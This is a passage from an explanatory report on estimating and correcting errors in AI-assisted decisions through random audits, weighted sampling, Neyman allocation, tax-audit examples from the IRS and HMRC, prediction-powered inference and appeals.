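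A different model can catch some of the errors. In the cardiology test, 27% of the accepted claims that a second AI judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. These figures imply that the disputed claims were about 4% of the total but contained about a third of the errors, although the estimate comes from five mistakes. *DECK* (2026) points out that a second model doesn't help when it has the same gap in its knowledge as the first.

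The second model also has to correct more errors than it introduces. On one set of articles, Chatterjee and colleagues selected the 216 least confident predictions, 90 of which were wrong. Replacing all 216 with another model's predictions corrected 24 errors and introduced 59.

Widening the review band works well when errors become gradually rarer with distance from the threshold, as they do with ordinary differences between examiners, but badly when errors are scattered. In the system with 100,000 decisions, reviewing the 1,000 cases in the band corrects 200 errors. If the 990 errors outside the band were evenly spread, the next 1,000 reviews would correct only about ten, and correcting half of the 990 would take about 49,500 reviews.

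Reviewers can do better than that if the errors form patterns, because finding one white dog helps them find others. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* describes a method that groups similar cases, samples from each group, then concentrates on the groups where reviewers find errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) searches for cases where the model makes more errors than its confidence predicts. At 99% confidence, about ten errors are expected in 1,000 cases, so ten in 50 would suggest the model is overconfident. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses active learning to find related errors in toxic comment detection from a few labelled examples. Once a team knows the pattern, it can retrain the model on suitable examples, which reduced confident errors in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted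 Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024).

The most general remedy is to review some cases that the system classifies as safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25. Adding ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27, because there were some errors it could not detect.

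| Remedy | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration with labels from the whole score range | General overconfidence; population changes, if the labels are recent | Individual errors among cases with the same score; wrong labels |
| Wider review band | Errors fairly close to the threshold | Errors with extreme scores, whatever their cause |
| Check for unfamiliar inputs | Inputs unlike the training data; some population changes | Familiar inputs whose meaning has changed; missing facts; wrong labels |
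| Second model | Mistakes specific to the first model | Mistakes and gaps in knowledge that both models share |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Higher error rates in known groups | Groups that nobody has recorded |
| Gathering new facts | Errors due to missing information | Cases that nobody chooses to investigate |
| Random audit | Errors at any score, including those of people who aim for a safe one | Errors that the reviewer would also make |

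Some methods combine audits with confidence scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents one that guarantees a limit on errors even if the scores are badly calibrated. In its data-labelling tests, an error means a disagreement with a human label, so a mistake that people make too doesn't count. Similarly, an auditor who randomly draws one of the ten fraudulent invoices will approve it unless the audit includes a call to the supplier.

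## Measuring errors among decisions nobody has checked

To estimate the number of errors outside the band, a team has to check some decisions that look safe. It can't check them all, so it checks a small random sample and scales up the results. The scaling works only if the team knows how likely each decision was to be selected.

### Scaling up from a sample

Suppose a team can review 500 of the 10,000 decisions in the running example. It randomly selects 400 from the 1,000 in the band and 100 from the 9,000 outside it. Reviewers find 80 errors in the band and one outside.

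Each decision in the band had a 40% chance of selection, so each error there stands for 2.5 errors. Each decision outside had a 1 in 90 chance, so the one error there stands for 90. The general formula is

estimated errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 / (chance of selection)

which gives 80 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 200 + 90 = 290. Statisticians call this the inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is right on average because an error with a 1 in 90 chance of selection counts as 90 when it turns up and as nothing the other 89 times. The model's scores can be badly calibrated without affecting this. Without the weights, the team would see 81 errors in 500 reviews and put the error rate at 16%, when it is really 2.9%.

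An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single audit. The band's figure is fairly precise, with a 95% range of about 170 to 230. Outside the band, finding one error in 100 reviews is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so there could be from 2 to 490 errors. If the true rate is 1%, reviewers will find no errors in 37% of such audits and at least two in 26%, which would give an estimate of 180 or more.

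### When an audit finds nothing

If a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three works because at an error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So if 300 reviews find no errors, the limit is about 1%, or 90 errors among the 9,000 decisions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 reviews that find no errors.

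Extra reviews inside the band don't help measure errors outside it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies systems that pick out a small pool of items from a large collection, and proves that labels from the included pool "certify nothing about missed mass". It also proves that any audit of this kind needs a minimum number of labels, however the cases are chosen.

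In the running example, the 9,000 decisions could contain no errors or 90 errors in random places. Until a reviewer checks one of those 90, the two cases look identical, so even an audit that adapts to what it finds will proceed the same way in both. After 300 checks, there is still a 5% chance that the audit has missed all 90. A team with a good clue about where the errors are can find some sooner, but it can't rule out errors in places the clue doesn't cover.

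### Correcting errors or counting them

To correct as many errors as possible, the team should put all 500 reviews in the band, where it will correct about 100.

The most precise way to estimate the total number of errors is to allocate reviews by a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no result with error rate p is the square root of p × (1 − p). That gives 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 for the band and 9,000 × 0.0995 = 895 for the rest. About 154 reviews therefore go to the band and 346 to the rest, and together they correct only about 34 errors.

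The last column of the table is the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true total of 290.

| Reviews in the band | Reviews outside | Errors corrected | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100 | No estimate |
| 400 | 100 | 81 | 90 |
| 250 | 250 | 53 | 60 |
| 154 | 346 | 34 | 56 |
| 50 | 450 | 15 | 69 |

An even split is nearly as precise as the split given by Neyman's rule and corrects about 50% more errors, so there is little reason to follow the rule exactly. The rule also requires knowing the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. A team that found no errors in its first 100 reviews outside the band, and assumed the true error rate there was zero, would calculate a standard deviation of zero and stop reviewing those decisions. The team should set a minimum number of reviews outside the band and keep to it.

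Random review also requires a lot of human work to guarantee a low error rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* uses it as a baseline, in which people would have to audit each decision with a probability of 95% to keep final errors below 5% however bad the AI is.

### Designs that do some of both

A team can serve both purposes, because the formula also works for decisions the team is certain to review. Their chance of selection is 1, so each error among them counts once.

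Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 25% of the 500 decisions closest to the threshold are wrong, and 15% of the next 500. The team could divide its reviews like this:

| Decisions | Reviews | Errors expected | Each error counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 closest to the threshold | All 400 | 100 | 1 |
| The other 600 in the band | 60 at random | 10 | 10 |
| The 9,000 outside | 40 at random | 0.4 | 225 |

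This corrects about 110 errors, compared with 125 if the team simply reviewed the closest 500. The 40 outside reviews will usually find nothing in any one batch. But after ten batches the team will have 400 of them, and if four contain errors, the 95% range for the error rate is about 0.3% to 2.5%. (Pooling the batches assumes that the rate has stayed the same.)

The team can also vary the chance of selection with predicted risk, as long as every decision has some chance of being selected. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method for auditing dataset labels. In one test, the goal was to assess the three worst of ten classes without knowing beforehand which three they were. The method therefore kept 70% of its sampling probability for simple random selection, so that it still audited classes outside the predicted worst three.

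Social networks need something similar to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, because violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of violating posts. A simple random sample of 1,000 views would contain about one of them, and the standard error of the estimated number of violating views would be about 1,000, as large as the true count. Suppose a model then picks out 10,000 suspicious views that include 800 of the violations. The standard error is lowest, at about 530, when 162 of the 1,000 reviews go to the suspicious views and 838 to the rest. Most of the reviews still go to views that look harmless, because the 200 violations among those 990,000 views are the hardest to count.

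### Tax audits

Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims its ordinary audits at returns that a scoring model rates as likely to need a large correction. Separately, its National Research Program groups returns by factors such as income and self-employment, selects some at random from each group, and has examiners check them almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay.

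The IRS also trains its scoring model on the random audits, but not on the ordinary ones, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It thus avoids the lender's problem of learning only from cases its own model selected. But this means auditing thousands of people a year who gave no cause for suspicion.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used different methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They then used each method to estimate the average under-reported tax.

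One method for choosing tax returns to review groups them by predicted risk. It picks a group at random, favoring riskier groups, and then draws a return at random from that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the reviewed returns can be weighted by the inverse of that chance to make estimates for all returns. Setting a minimum chance of selection for each group keeps any single return from getting an enormous weight.

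| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest risk, with some chosen at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Known chances, rising with risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Known chances, more even | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
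| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The methods in the first four rows found similar amounts of tax, with differences small enough to be due to chance, but their population estimates differed much more. Choosing the riskiest returns gave a biased estimate because the model that produced it had learned mostly from risky returns. Using known selection probabilities removed nearly all of this bias.

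The "spread" column shows how much the estimate varied between repeated runs. Combining it with the average error gives a typical miss of about 31% for the unbiased method, which selects cases with known chances that rise with risk, 19% for choosing the highest-risk cases, and 10% for adding some random audits and estimating with a model. The unbiased method's misses go in both directions, so they should shrink when the agency averages several years, while a consistent bias would not. Henderson and colleagues argue that an estimate without a guarantee of being unbiased is unacceptable for many public purposes, but a company that just wants a good figure for this month could reasonably accept one.

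Measuring errors also burdens the people audited. Over half of the random audits led to a change of less than $200, so most of that burden fell on people who had done little or nothing wrong.

### A shrinking random sample

The IRS has since cut the random programme and begun selecting some of the returns by risk. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a switch to AI models for choosing the returns. The research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random within groups covering all taxpayers and chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to lead to a large change in tax.

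Smaller samples make it harder to measure error rates within particular groups. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners, and the new one includes fewer than 500 a year. For a simple random sample and an error rate near 50%, that widens the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to more than 4. The IRS told GAO that it was looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits. Unless it accounted for how it chose those returns, adding them would bring back the bias that random audits are meant to avoid.

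The results are also slow to arrive. Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in fall 2025 is late and that the latest projections, for tax year 2022, still rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The research group has lost 63 people who worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Random audits also have to compete for fewer examiners. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff.

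HMRC, the UK tax authority, also uses random checks as one of the main sources for its tax gap estimate. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* argues that it checks too few small businesses, at 17 per 100,000 compared with around 100 in other countries. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the share of the population they cover. Five hundred audits give almost the same margin of error in a country with 500,000 businesses as in one with 5 million. TaxWatch also complains more broadly that nobody can be sure of the gap's level or trend, and a small sample does make both hard to establish. An HMRC official has suggested that changes in how it measures small businesses could explain the entire apparent rise in the UK's tax gap.

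### When the auditors are wrong

An audit counts only the errors that auditors recognise. The IRS adjusts for this with a statistical method that, in effect, uses the results of examiners who find more errors to estimate what the others missed. According to GAO, the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals under-report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

That is a very large correction to rest on a method the IRS has had trouble checking, since officials say they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The method also can't correct for problems that every examiner misses. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. If the usual examiners rarely notice the issues that specialists find, the official estimate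 leaves those issues out.

When errors are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed errors do. Suppose 1% of the decisions outside the band are wrong, and an auditor catches them all but also objects to 1% of the correct ones. In 300 reviews, the auditor will report about six errors, half of them false alarms, and the estimated error rate will be about double the true rate. A second person can correct this by checking only the six reported errors. Finding the errors that auditors miss takes more work, since a second person has to repeat some of the reviews that found nothing.

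### Combining AI labels with human ones

A team that can afford only a few human labels may be able to get thousands from another AI model. These will contain mistakes, but prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct for them:

estimate = average AI label over all cases + average of (human label − AI label) over the cases people checked

If the AI finds too many errors, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s.

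Suppose a second model checks the 9,000 decisions outside the band and disputes 180 of them. It is right about 60 of those and misses another 30 errors. People check 300 of the 9,000 decisions at random. The second model's labels give an error rate of 2%. The correction from the human checks lowers this by 1 percentage point on average, giving the correct rate of 1%, or 90 errors.

In this case, however, the second model makes the estimate worse. It mislabels 150 decisions (120 false alarms and 30 misses), but there are only 90 errors to find, so the gap between human and AI labels varies more than the human labels do. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the AI labels by a weight that the team estimates from the data. Here the best weight is about a third. If the 300 decisions included nine disputed ones instead of the expected six, and four errors instead of the expected three,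 human labels alone would give an estimate of 120 errors. PPI++ adjusts for the extra disputed decisions, which lowers the estimate to about 90.

The second model is even more useful if it helps choose which decisions people check. Neyman's rule would give 43 of the 300 reviews to the disputed decisions and 257 to the rest, and the results would then be weighted to account for that split.

| Use of 300 human reviews outside the band | Standard error of the estimate |
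|---|---|
| Random, human labels only | 52 |
| Random, AI labels at full weight | 67 |
| Random, AI labels at the best weight | 46 |
| More reviews for disputed decisions | 35 |

With the last option, reviewers would also find about 15 errors, compared with three in a random sample. So a second model can reduce the conflict between correcting errors and counting them.

Newer methods automate such choices. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single budget to choose which AI models to run on each case, and sends people the cases where the most uncertainty remains. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also combines several models, and shifts from cheap ones to more accurate, expensive ones as the budget grows.

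### Dividing labels among many tasks

Most organisations need to measure more than one thing. A company might use AI to classify complaints, score calls and flag reviews, and have a single team of people to check all three. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, extend Neyman's rule to this situation. The number of human labels for each task should be proportional to

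√(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

where the remaining variance is how much human labels still vary after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If two tasks are equally important and equally expensive to label, and one has four times the remaining variance, it should get twice as many labels.

The remaining variance is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it as labels come in. It collects three labels for each task, then repeatedly gives the next label to the task where one more would help most for its cost. It assumes that each task's variance is somewhat higher than the current estimate, so that it doesn't neglect a task whose first few labels made the variance look low by chance.

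In a simulation with 100 tasks, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, for which GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. The simulated tasks differed more in difficulty. The AI also predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of the survey questions, so its predictions were no help there.

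The equal split did better on the survey when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers to one were nearly all the same, the method estimated that more labels would add little and assigned them to other questions while its estimate was still poor. Rare errors in AI decisions would cause the same problem, so a team measuring them should start with far more than three reviews for each group. The method's added complexity is more worthwhile when tasks differ greatly in importance, cost and difficulty. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed to vary all three together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

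### Labels collected for training

Active learning usually selects the cases a model is least sure about, a method called uncertainty sampling. The resulting labels can be useful for training but very misleading as a measure of the model's performance.

Chatbot developers face this problem when they collect preference comparisons (which of two replies is better) and send people only the pairs on which an AI judge has low confidence. Suppose the judge has high confidence on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and its choices would match people's on 95% of those. It has low confidence on the other 200, and its choices would match people's on 55% of them.

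If people label only the 200 less confident pairs, the AI judge will appear to do little better than a coin toss, even though it would agree with people on 87% of all pairs. Weighting can't fix this, because the 800 confident pairs had no chance of being chosen for human review.

The developer could also send people 40 of the confident pairs, chosen at random. Each would count as 20 pairs. If the AI judge agrees with people on 38 of the 40, the estimate is 38 × 20 = 760 agreements among the confident pairs. Adding the 110 from the uncertain pairs gives 870 out of 1,000. This takes 20% more human labels. A proper measurement would need more than 40 pairs, for the reasons given earlier, but even 40 would probably reveal a judge that was wrong on a quarter of the cases it was confident about.

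Errors are also harder to measure when earlier answers determine which cases people review next. For example, a team ranking chatbots might ask people mostly to compare models whose order is still unclear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier answers, and it presents a ranking method that doesn't need this assumption. A team without such a method can keep a separate random sample and use only that for measurement.

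### Appeals and disagreement between models

Appeals reveal errors at any score and use none of the review budget until someone complains. In *How AI Can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that people review some medical decisions, such as organ allocation, only on appeal. They point out that the reviewer can consider facts about the case that the AI never had.

Appeals miss errors that benefit the person concerned. A candidate who passed by mistake won't complain, and neither will someone whose tax return was accepted even though it understates their income. People also can't appeal a mistake they don't know about, such as a missed cancer, and some who do know won't appeal. If half of the 90 errors outside the band harm the person concerned, and a fifth of those people appeal, appeals will reveal nine errors.

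The team can't infer the 90 from those nine, because it doesn't know how likely each person was to appeal. As with rescored exams in Texas and appeals against removed posts, the share of challenges that succeed is little guide to the error rate among unchallenged decisions. The team can estimate that rate by auditing a random sample of them.

Disagreement between models can reveal errors in either direction, regardless of who benefits from them. In the example of the second model, reviewing all 180 disputed decisions would correct 60 errors, or one for every three reviews, compared with one for every five inside the band. But the 30 errors that both models make would remain. If two models share most of their errors, a low rate of disagreement doesn't show that their decisions are accurate.

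The overlap between two methods of finding errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by catching some fish, marking them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose reviewers find 60 errors by checking disagreements and nine through appeals, and six errors are in both groups. Checking disagreements found two thirds of the errors that appeals found. If it also found two thirds of all errors, there were 90 in total, and both methods missed 27 of them.

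This requires the two detectors to be independent, and they often aren't. If people mostly appeal against obvious mistakes, and a second model mostly flags the same ones, all nine appeals might be among the 60. The calculation would then give a total of 60 errors, implying that none were left to find. Reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and neither model flagged would help test this, although even 300 reviews without an error could not rule out an error rate of about 1%.
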